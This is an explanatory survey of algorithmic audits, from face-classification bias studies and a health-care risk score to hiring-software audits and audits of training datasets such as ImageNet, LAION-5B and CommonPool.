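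Some of the standard test sets were more than three-quarters male or more than 90 per cent lighter-skinned, so a service could fail on darker-skinned women and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and grouped the steps into lighter and darker. Women made up 44.6 per cent of the set, and darker-skinned people 46.4 per cent.

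Overall error rates ranged from about 6 to 12 per cent. No service exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, while the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent. Testing by sex or skin type alone would have hidden the highest error rates. IBM's service, for instance, misclassified about 20 per cent of all women and 22 per cent of all darker-skinned people.

Splitting a test set this way leaves fewer faces in each group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small combined groups often report noise as bias. The gap here is far too wide to be noise. The set had about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95 per cent interval around IBM's error rate of 34.7 per cent runs from roughly 29 to 40. Chance is a bigger concern when errors are rare, since an error rate of 1.5 per cent in a group this size means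 only four women were misclassified.

### The re-audit

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test to find out whether the first audit had changed anything. They retested the three companies it had named, added Amazon and the small firm Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in 2018 audit | Error, darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error, all faces, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
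|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions that improved their worst results without making the service worse for anyone else. Amazon's and Kairos's results were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini attributed the improvements to the way the first audit was published. The three companies had each received the paper on 19 December 2017, without being told which other companies it covered. The *New York Times* reported the results with names on 9 February 2018, and two weeks later Buolamwini presented them at the first meeting of a new academic conference on fairness.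 IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Each company could see its competitors' results, which gave it a commercial reason to catch up.

The comparison is suggestive, but five companies are too few to show that naming caused the improvement. Both unnamed companies did worse than all three named ones, but there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so the permutation test that AdFisher used cannot give a p-value below 0.10. The test also assumes that the companies to be named were chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added the two unnamed companies for specific reasons, Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Nobody had tested either in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies also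 received a private warning, bad press and a description of the fault all at once, and any of these might have been enough to prompt the improvement. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* quotes Ruchir Puri of IBM, who said that the company's new model was much more balanced on this kind of test and stressed the influence of training data.

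### Amazon's objections

In January 2019, a day after the re-audit appeared in the press, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published Matt Wood's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, which called the research misleading. Wood wrote that guessing a person's gender is facial analysis, whereas police use facial recognition, which matches a face against stored photographs and relies on different technology. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the news coverage.

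The distinction is real, and the paper had invited confusion by describing the original audit's aim as exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". But it does not excuse the errors, because Amazon also sold the gender feature. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 AI researchers had signed a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police. According to the software news site DevClass, the signatories replied that Raji and Buolamwini had not claimed to measure the accuracy of recognition, but had shown why companies should test their face products on combined groups.

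Wood also objected that the test ignored confidence scores. Amazon told police to rely only on matches with at least 99 per cent confidence, whereas the re-audit took whichever gender label scored higher. IBM counted only answers above 99 per cent confidence on its own copy of the test, and so reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, against the re-audit's 17 per cent. Both figures are correct, but IBM's excludes the faces on which its model was unsure, so a developer who needs an answer for every photograph will get an error rate closer to 17 per cent.

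Finally, Wood said that Amazon had improved the product in November, after the test. The company had since run it on more than 12,000 photographs from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. Amazon gave no error rates for any group, so outsiders had little to check.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, reported on a much larger test of face recognition, the task that Amazon said mattered. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on some 18 million government photographs of more than 8 million people. NIST tests software that developers submit and publishes the results by name. Amazon had not taken part, and AWS said that nobody could download Rekognition and test it elsewhere.

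The tests measured two kinds of error. In a false non-match, the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, as when a phone won't unlock for its owner. In a false match, it matches photographs of two different people, which can let in an impostor or lead police to the wrong suspect. False non-matches differed little between groups, but in one-to-one comparisons many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data were part of the cause. In database searches, African American women had the highest rate of false matches, though a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups.

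Amazon was right that accuracy in gender classification is a poor guide to accuracy in face matching, but the accuracy of matching also differed by race. NIST still runs its tests and publishes false match rates for new algorithms by sex, age and region of birth. The best software now makes far fewer errors for every group, but false match rates still differ between groups and are often highest for older women born in West Africa.

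The gap also depends on the settings a customer chooses. In December 2025 the British government published tests of a face recognition program that police used to search a national database. At one setting, searches for white people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Amazon had responded to such concerns by saying that a match should be only one element in a human decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* questions whether this is enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its remaining errors are in hard cases that a reviewer may not be able to correct.

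### A health-care score that predicted the wrong thing

Auditors of face-recognition software had measured gaps in accuracy between groups but could only guess at the cause. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan could go further in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), because they had a hospital's records. Many American hospitals used a commercial score to pick patients for a programme that gives extra care to people with complex needs. The researchers had the scores, diagnoses, test results and bills of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, and they knew what the software was built to predict.

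Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among those at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both races. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore understated Black patients' need. The researchers estimated that if the programme had treated equally sick Black and white patients alike, the Black share of those automatically enrolled would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

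Rearrest data may have the same weakness in the COMPAS dispute, but nobody has a separate record of undetected crime to check it against. The hospital did have a separate record of how ill people were, so the auditors could compare the bills with actual illness. An outsider who knew only the scores and the bills would have found the product well calibrated.

The researchers contacted the model's maker, which they did not name, and it confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Because they knew the cause, they could work with the maker to test a remedy. They changed the model to predict health as well as cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. This experiment doesn't show how many hospitals later used a corrected score.

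### Public naming as a lever

These cases suggest that naming a company helps when nobody defends the fault, new training data can reduce it and customers can compare suppliers, as with Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. Northpointe disputed the accusation against it, which depended on a contested measure of fairness. The health-care researchers got a technical fix without naming the maker, but they had the evidence to convince it, and the prospect of publication may have helped. Birhane and colleagues reviewed hundreds of later audits and found that effects such as a redesign or a recall remained fairly uncommon.

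Companies named in an audit also tend to fix what the auditor measured. IBM tried to address its lack of varied faces by building a new dataset from Flickr photographs, without the owners' consent. Better gender classification did not satisfy people who opposed police face recognition however accurate it was. Companies met some of their demands in June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners and lawmakers had cited *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but the companies acted within days of one another under pressure from the protests. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-classification feature, which had been the most accurate of the five audited in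 2018.

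## Companies audit themselves, 2018–2022

The auditors of COMPAS, the face-classification services and the health-care score could test only products already in use. By the time they published, judges had seen COMPAS scores and hospitals had used the health-care score to select patients. From about 2018, some technology companies tried to catch faults earlier by having their own staff audit systems in development. Others examined products already in use or let outsiders examine them.

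Unlike a customer with an API, employees can see things such as the training data and earlier versions of a model, so they can trace a fault to the decision that caused it. Companies also needed to keep the promises they had made about AI. By 2019, at least 63 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, but the industry had no proven method for checking whether a product met them.

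### A five-stage internal audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed such a method. Most of them worked at Google, and Raji had led the re-audit of face-classification services. They borrowed from makers of aircraft and medical devices, who document a product's risks before anyone uses it. To illustrate the method, they invented a consultancy with two clients and five AI principles, including privacy and non-discrimination. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants software that screens for child abuse.

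The audit starts with **scoping**, when the product team hands over its requirements document and a statement of the principles it has accepted. Before testing anything, the auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment of who could be harmed and how badly. The harm could range from a faulty photo booth annoying or excluding a customer to a faulty abuse screen separating a family or leading to a child's death.

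In the **mapping** stage, the auditors map the people involved and diagram the system, then interview the engineers and write up the findings as a field study. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a list used in safety engineering of what could go wrong and with what consequences. For the booth, the list includes the possibility that the camera might not respond to autistic customers or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

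**Artifact collection** means using a checklist to gather the engineers' records. The auditors can make the team write any that are missing. Two of the records were recent inventions. A datasheet describes how people collected a dataset and what it is suitable for. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. The booth's model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof of happiness, and the datasheet shows that 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. Model cards have spread well beyond audits, and AI developers still publish them, or longer "system cards", with new models.

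During **testing**, the auditors feed the system inputs they expect to cause trouble. They record the results and rate each failure by likelihood and severity in a risk chart. They find that the booth works less well for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the consultancy's principle of non-discrimination.

The last stage is **reflection**, in which the auditors compare the results with the principles, update the failure analysis and agree with the engineers on how to fix the problems. They file all the documents in a design history and summarise them in an audit report. The team can go ahead with the booth if it retrains the model on more varied faces, lets customers choose whether to use the automatic shutter and explains how their pictures are stored. The consultancy may have to suspend or cancel the child-abuse project.

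Both clients in the example are invented, so it shows how to follow the procedure but not whether the procedure works. It also does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues saw internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks, because the company chooses the principles and the auditors share its interests.

### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020, Twitter users posted examples of the site's automatic image previews showing a white face and cutting out a Black one. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for racial and gender bias before launch and found none. One user ran 92 trials, but a sample that small gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a modest bias.

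Three Twitter employees then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). The software predicted which point in a picture would most attract the eye and cropped the picture around it. The employees placed two celebrity portraits side by side, one from each of two groups, and recorded which face contained that point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. When white women were paired with Black men, the point fell on the woman's face 63.5 per cent of the time, an impact ratio of 0.57 (36.5 ÷ 63.5). Overall, according to Twitter's announcement of the findings, the point fell on the woman's face in about 58 per cent of pairings with men, and on the white person's face in about 54 per cent of pairings with Black people.

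The margin of error was one percentage point, but it covers only chance variation in how portraits were paired. The smallest group had 213 portraits, which the test used repeatedly, and celebrities may not resemble the people in ordinary users' pictures.

When the researchers scored each portrait alone and then compared the scores, the software favoured Black men over white men. This suggests the surroundings mattered, perhaps because lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in these portraits. Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies. In a sample of 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, at most three crops in each group missed the head, usually because the software cropped to something like a number on a sports shirt.

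Yee and colleagues concluded that equal rates would not solve the problem. Two faces often had almost the same score, but the software always chose the higher one, so a tiny difference decided who appeared every time anyone posted the picture. They recommended letting users choose the crop instead. In May 2021, Twitter began showing standard-sized photographs uncropped in its phone apps.

Twitter also published the code, and that August it held a "bias bounty" at the hacker conference DEF CON, offering prizes of up to $3,500 for harms that its staff had missed. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them to raise their scores. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Other entrants found that the software neglected people with white hair and favoured English over Arabic text. Twitter's own test had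 covered only race and gender.

### Political amplification on Twitter

In October 2021, Twitter published a study that no outsider could have run. When it introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it had kept a random group of users on a feed that simply showed the newest posts first. Huszár and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with users who had the ranked feed. They measured

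amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached) / (share of newest-first users reached) − 1.

In Britain, the ranked feed increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 176 per cent and of Labour politicians' posts by 112 per cent. The mainstream right got a larger boost than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, with Germany the exception. In the United States, the ranked feed also favoured right-leaning news sources.

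Random assignment shows that the ranked feed caused the difference in reach, but not why. The software may have favoured something about the posts themselves or responded to how people reacted to them. Outsiders later adapted the measure for sock puppets. During the 2024 US election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared posts recommended to left- and right-leaning accounts with those recommended to politically balanced ones. The comparison shows how recommendations vary with the accounts a user follows, but not what the same user would see without ranking.

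### The civil rights audit of Facebook

Facebook commissioned an outside audit of its civil rights record after pressure from campaigners and members of Congress. Laura Murphy, a civil-liberties advocate, began the audit in 2018 with a team from the law firm Relman Colfax. It covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, not Instagram or WhatsApp. Facebook had not promised to publish the results, but it published three reports, the last in July 2020.

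*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) credited the company with real changes. For instance, Facebook had agreed in a legal settlement to stop advertisers from using age, gender or postcode to target advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. But it had also exempted politicians from fact-checking and left up three posts by President Trump that the auditors believed broke its rules on violence and voter suppression. They called its approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, described the review's effect as profound in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020).

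The auditors learned less about Facebook's AI. The company had built a tool, Fairness Flow, to compare a model's accuracy across groups. During India's 2019 general election, staff used it to check whether a model could recognise political posts equally well in different languages and regions. Teams did not have to use the tool, however. The auditors also did not get full details of this and other trial programmes, so they could not judge whether the programmes worked. Murphy and Cacace recommended making such checks compulsory for every team that builds models. They also wanted civil-rights reviewers from outside the product teams to be able to stop a launch. Facebook appointed a vice-president for civil rights in January 2021.

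### Two audits of hiring software

In 2020, two makers of hiring software gave outsiders access on different terms. HireVue, which scores video interviews and games, hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) reports the results. pymetrics, which assesses applicants through games, invited a team from Northeastern University, which published its findings in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021).

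| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use of ready-made tests for early-career applicants | Whether the standard process for building models enforces the four-fifths rule |
| Evidence | Company documents and interviews with staff, a client and applicants' advocates | Source code, seven completed client projects and the data from one of them |
| Left out | Tests tailored to a client | Combined groups, such as Black women, and whether the games predict job performance |
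| Payment | HireVue paid the consultancy | pymetrics paid the university through a grant, before seeing the results |
| Publication | HireVue released the report to readers who accepted a legal agreement | The auditors could publish after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems |

The consultancy ORCAA reported that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and ORCAA found one unexpected difference between ethnic groups in this share. Minority applicants gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in referrals to human scorers but does not show that the applicants got fairer scores. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that it had made the changes.

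The pymetrics auditors tried to make the product fail. The company trains a model on games played by a client's best employees, usually 50 to 100 people, and then tests it on more than 10,000 past players. It promises to release the model only if every race and sex has an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Wilson and colleagues fed the software manipulated employee data but could not get a biased model past its checks. They found that a data scientist could skip the checks and upload a model by hand, which pymetrics guarded against with a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer. The auditors considered these safeguards reasonable and concluded that the company had passed.

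Leaving out combined groups, such as Black women, made the test easier to pass. Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of white men, 50 per cent of white women, 50 per cent of Black men and 40 per cent of Black women, and the groups are equally large. Women and Black applicants then each have an impact ratio of 45 ÷ 55 = 0.82, so the model complies. But the ratio for Black women compared with white men is only 0.67. pymetrics had wanted to look at combined groups, but US regulators do not require it, and choosing a less accurate model for the sake of these groups could have exposed the company to legal challenge.

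Alex Engler compared the two audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021) and judged the pymetrics one much more thorough, although it did not publish the finished models' bias figures. Engler wrote that the HireVue exercise might count only as a case study or review under proper standards. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity offers a course for auditors, told HR Brew that neither company's report was an audit (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). Four pymetrics employees co-authored the academic paper, though the university team says that they did not alter its methods or results. The team put the contract and budget online so that readers could judge its independence, as Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* explains. Both products later came under New York City's hiring law.

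### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound. HireVue's press release (2021) quoted the consultancy's favourable sentence, and Engler accused the company of misrepresenting the audit for good publicity. HireVue's data chief said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the release had made the audit's limited scope clear and that the case examined was "representative", but the audit report describes it as "not necessarily common or representative". Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, also rejected Engler's charge in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* (2021), while Jacob Appel of ORCAA said that the lack of legal standards had contributed to the dispute.

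*Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that auditors in other fields have been compromised when the auditee chose, paid or employed them. Companies can also decline an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that clients' lawyers often advised against one, because a company that learns of a fault it can't fix can no longer claim ignorance. Companies that volunteer may therefore be the ones most confident of passing.

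The best defense of internal audits is that only insiders can see how a product's design decisions were made and stop its release. Such audits can prevent harm without making the company accountable to anyone outside it. Amazon's staff, for example, found that an experimental résumé-screening program marked down women, and the company eventually abandoned it. Amazon did not disclose the fault, which became public only when Reuters reported it in 2018.

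Internal auditors also depend on the managers whose decisions they question, as safety teams at frontier developers still do. Timnit Gebru, who helped write the five-stage framework, left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said she had resigned. Two months later Google fired Mitchell, another co-author, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

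The Twitter team behind the cropping study and the bias bounty lasted until November 2022. A week after buying the company, Elon Musk laid off about half of its staff, including Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, and nearly all of the team's other members. Chowdhury later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. Twitter, now X, has since released some of the code that ranks its feed, but appears to have published no more internal audits like the cropping study or the bounty.

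## Audits of training datasets, 2019–2026

Outsiders who audit a finished model usually see only its answers, but some training datasets are public. Since about 2019, researchers have audited these datasets to check what they contain, whether the labels are right and whether anyone agreed to the use of the material.

Many models may learn from one dataset, so a fault in it can explain failures in many products. Some faults also do harm regardless of what a model learns from them. A leaked passport, for example, stays exposed as long as people can download it. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that helped start the boom in image recognition, was an early target of audits. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen publicised its insulting labels for pictures of people. ImageNet's own curators concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories for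 people should stay, as Prabhu and Birhane recount in *Large Datasets* (2020).

### How a checked sample becomes an estimate

Nobody can look through billions of items, so auditors download the dataset, or a random sample of it, and use software to pick out suspicious items. The software may search for keywords or use a classifier, which scores every item for a trait such as nudity. If child-protection groups or others have already catalogued the material auditors are looking for, the software can compare files with that catalogue. People then check the flagged items, or a random selection if there are too many, and the auditors use the share confirmed to estimate how common the problem is.

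Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets. The largest, QuickDraw, holds 50,426,266 doodles, each labelled with what a player of an online game was trying to draw. The researchers trained a model on part of the collection and used it to predict labels for the rest, repeating this with different parts so that no prediction came from a model trained on the same drawing. They estimated how many labels were wrong from the disagreements between predictions and labels, then flagged that number of drawings, 6,825,383, starting with the most doubtful.

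They then showed a random 2,500 of the flagged drawings to workers on Mechanical Turk, five workers per drawing. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this test 1,870 of the labels were wrong, so the share of correct flags was

p = 1,870 / 2,500 = 0.748.

Multiplying the 6,825,383 flags by 0.748 gives about 5.1 million wrong labels, or 10.1 per cent of the dataset. Northcutt and colleagues gave no error range for this figure, but the reasoning used for the résumé experiment supplies one. If software flags F items and people check a random n of them, the 95 per cent interval is

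F × ( p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ) ).

Here it runs from 4.99 to 5.22 million, or 9.9 to 10.4 per cent of the dataset. Checking 2,500 drawings is enough because the margin around p depends on how many items people check, and hardly at all on how many the software flagged.

The interval leaves out wrong labels that the model never flagged. To estimate how many there are, an auditor would also have to check a sample of the 43.6 million unflagged drawings. If a random 1,000 included 20 wrong labels, that would add about 870,000 errors, with an interval from 490,000 to 1.25 million. This interval is more than three times as wide as the first because each drawing in the second sample represents 43,600 drawings, compared with only 2,730 in the first.

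The estimate depends even more on what counts as an error. The 1,870 include 563 drawings on which the workers reached no majority and 240 that most workers thought matched neither the original label nor the model's. Most workers preferred the model's label for only 1,047 drawings, and counting just those would cut the estimate to 2.9 million.

A study of ten datasets found that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong. Workers confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as errors on average, so reporting every flag would have roughly doubled the reported error rate. Developers use most of these labels to test models, so wrong labels can lead them to choose the wrong model. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 test labels were wrong. Correcting them left the ranking of models unchanged, but larger models did worse than smaller ones on the corrected images because they had learned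 to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. A 6 per cent rise in the share of originally mislabelled images would have put the smaller ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50. The study appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in the year the conference began inviting papers that audit datasets.

### Tiny Images

Some faults in a dataset are visible in its list of labels, so an auditor doesn't need to estimate them. MIT researchers built Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels each, by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet includes slurs, so some of the labels were slurs. Prabhu and Birhane went through the categories and counted the pictures filed under offensive words.

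They also examined the best-known version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The two researchers used models to estimate the age and sex of the people shown and to score each picture for nudity, then used the results to compile by hand a list of pornographic pictures and pictures taken without consent. They could easily identify people in such pictures, most of them women, with commercial face-search engines. They therefore told the curators about the problem but did not publish where the pictures were.

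MIT withdrew Tiny Images in the summer of 2020, after the press reported the findings. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the curators' explanation that the images were too many and too small for people to recognise their contents reliably, which ruled out cleaning the collection by hand. The withdrawal did not affect datasets that other researchers had already drawn from Tiny Images. Northcutt and colleagues included two of these, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, among the ten datasets they tested in 2021.

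### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Developers of image generators needed far larger collections. In 2021 the non-profit LAION released LAION-400M, a table of 400 million links to web images with their captions. LAION took the links and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used an AI model to keep only images that seemed to match their captions. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported that the dataset included images and captions of rape and pornography, as well as racist slurs and malign stereotypes.

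These findings showed that such material was present but did not measure how common it was. A follow-up, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), measured hateful captions and found a rate nearly 12 per cent higher in a later LAION set of two billion pairs than in LAION-400M. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), another team labelled the people shown throughout that dataset to find out whether such patterns carry over into models. They attributed 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in two well-known image models to how often men and women appeared with particular concepts in the data.

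LAION-5B followed in 2022 with more than five billion links, and the makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the dataset. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. Because such images are illegal to possess, Thiel could not use the usual human check and instead compared hashes, short codes computed from image files, with those of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies, because any change to a file completely changes its hash. Perceptual hashes can also match resized or recompressed copies, since these changes alter the hash only slightly. To find abuse images that were not already known, Thiel used classifiers and looked for entries that closely resembled known ones. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation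 Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the images themselves, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is about one validated image per 5.8 million links. A random sample of a million links would probably have contained none, so lists of known files are much more useful than sampling for finding material this rare.

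LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a reporter only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed as early as 2021 whether their data might contain such images.

In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and with Thiel's hashes, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It called this number an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But the limit covers only images that those organisations already knew about, and most of the hashes they supplied would not match a resized copy.

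LAION also removed about 65 million links whose captions contained suspicious words and whose images its own classifier had scored as almost certainly unsafe. Most of these led to nothing illegal. Removing them also helped hide the few links that matched the lists, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can't tell which of the deleted links those were. Owners of old copies can use the same comparison to clean them, but it doesn't change models that developers have already trained.

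### Personal data in CommonPool

In April 2023 another group of researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion images and captions. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times by 2025. The makers warned that CommonPool very probably contained sensitive data, and their download program blurs faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues tested how well the blurring worked.

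The researchers ran Amazon's face detector on a random sample of 100,000 images, and it found faces in 1,445 where the dataset's own detector had found none. They looked at all 1,445 and confirmed real human faces in 854, while the others showed drawings or no face at all. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 109 million images with unblurred faces. The researchers gave a range of 100 to 119 million, slightly wider than the usual formula would give, because they allowed for making several estimates at once. The true number is probably higher, since both detectors will have missed some faces. Most of the faces the researchers found were too small to identify easily.

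To find documents, the team extracted the text from images in a random 0.1% of the dataset and searched it for terms such as "curriculum vitae".

| Stage of the résumé search | Images |
|---|---|
| Matched the search and could still be downloaded | 3,634 |
| Showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched a real person's online profile or a news report on at least three details | 168 |
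| Estimate for the whole dataset | 136,000 to 200,000 |

Some of the résumés gave the writer's disability, race or children's dates of birth. The team also found credit cards, passports and driving licences, but did not estimate how many there were. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in the sample no longer worked. The figures therefore cover what a new user would get. People who downloaded the dataset in 2023 may still hold images that their owners have since taken down.

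Hong and colleagues argue that European privacy law covers this material even though it came from public web pages. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt much of the information that people have made public themselves.

### Licences and permission to crawl

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, audits the sources of training data and the terms of its use. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models, or train them further for tasks such as answering questions. Annotators collected licence information from hosting sites and the paper that introduced each dataset. They checked that the licence covered the data, not only the accompanying code, and recorded whether it allowed commercial use.

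The hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and the annotators' search reduced this to 30 per cent. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data, 66 per cent of the licences analysed were in a different category of use from the one the annotators assigned, and the listed category was often more permissive than the dataset's author had intended. A company could therefore break an author's terms while believing it had followed them. Even a correctly listed licence may not settle whether the text can be used, because the maker of a dataset often doesn't own the text in it.

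The group next examined whether website owners allow their pages to be copied. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked these files monthly from 2016 to April 2024, using an archive of old web pages. The sample came from the sites behind three open text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It combined nearly 4,000 of the largest sites, which supply much of the text, with 10,000 chosen at random from those common to all three collections.

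| Share of text from sites that shut out at least one AI-related crawler | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

No single developer lost access to this much text. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI's crawler held 25.9 per cent of the text, while those that blocked Meta's held 4.1 per cent. The restrictions removed nothing from the three collections, which date from 2023 or earlier. They affect only later collections, and only if crawlers obey robots.txt, which is not legally binding. Terms of service may be easier to enforce in court, and by 2024 they restricted crawling for 45 per cent of the text in C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

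More recent studies count websites rather than amounts of text, so their results can't be compared directly with these figures. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 13.4 per cent of the 100,000 most popular sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, as did 25.2 per cent of the top thousand. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60 per cent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. Developers who respect these requests not to crawl may therefore end up with a less reliable mix of news, though neither study measured the effect on a model.

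### An AI agent as auditor

Most of these audits covered English. FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages, uses one set of filters for all of them, and its makers asked speakers to check their own languages. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave part of this work to an AI agent. The agent could search and count the 26.5 million Slovak documents but could read at most 300 per run. Its instructions did not say what faults to expect. For each fault the agent found, it wrote a rule to select the affected documents. A Slovak speaker then labelled a sample without knowing which rule had selected each document.

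In three runs, which cost less than $3 each, the agent produced seven rules, six of which were supported by the labels. The rule for the largest fault, a network of machine-generated pages that had passed the filters, selected 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32 per cent of the collection. The speaker had labelled only 19 of these and judged 14 defective, or 74 per cent (95 per cent interval, 51 to 88 per cent), so the number of defective documents among those selected could be anywhere from about 720,000 to 1.24 million. Of 25 documents chosen at random from the whole collection, two were defective.

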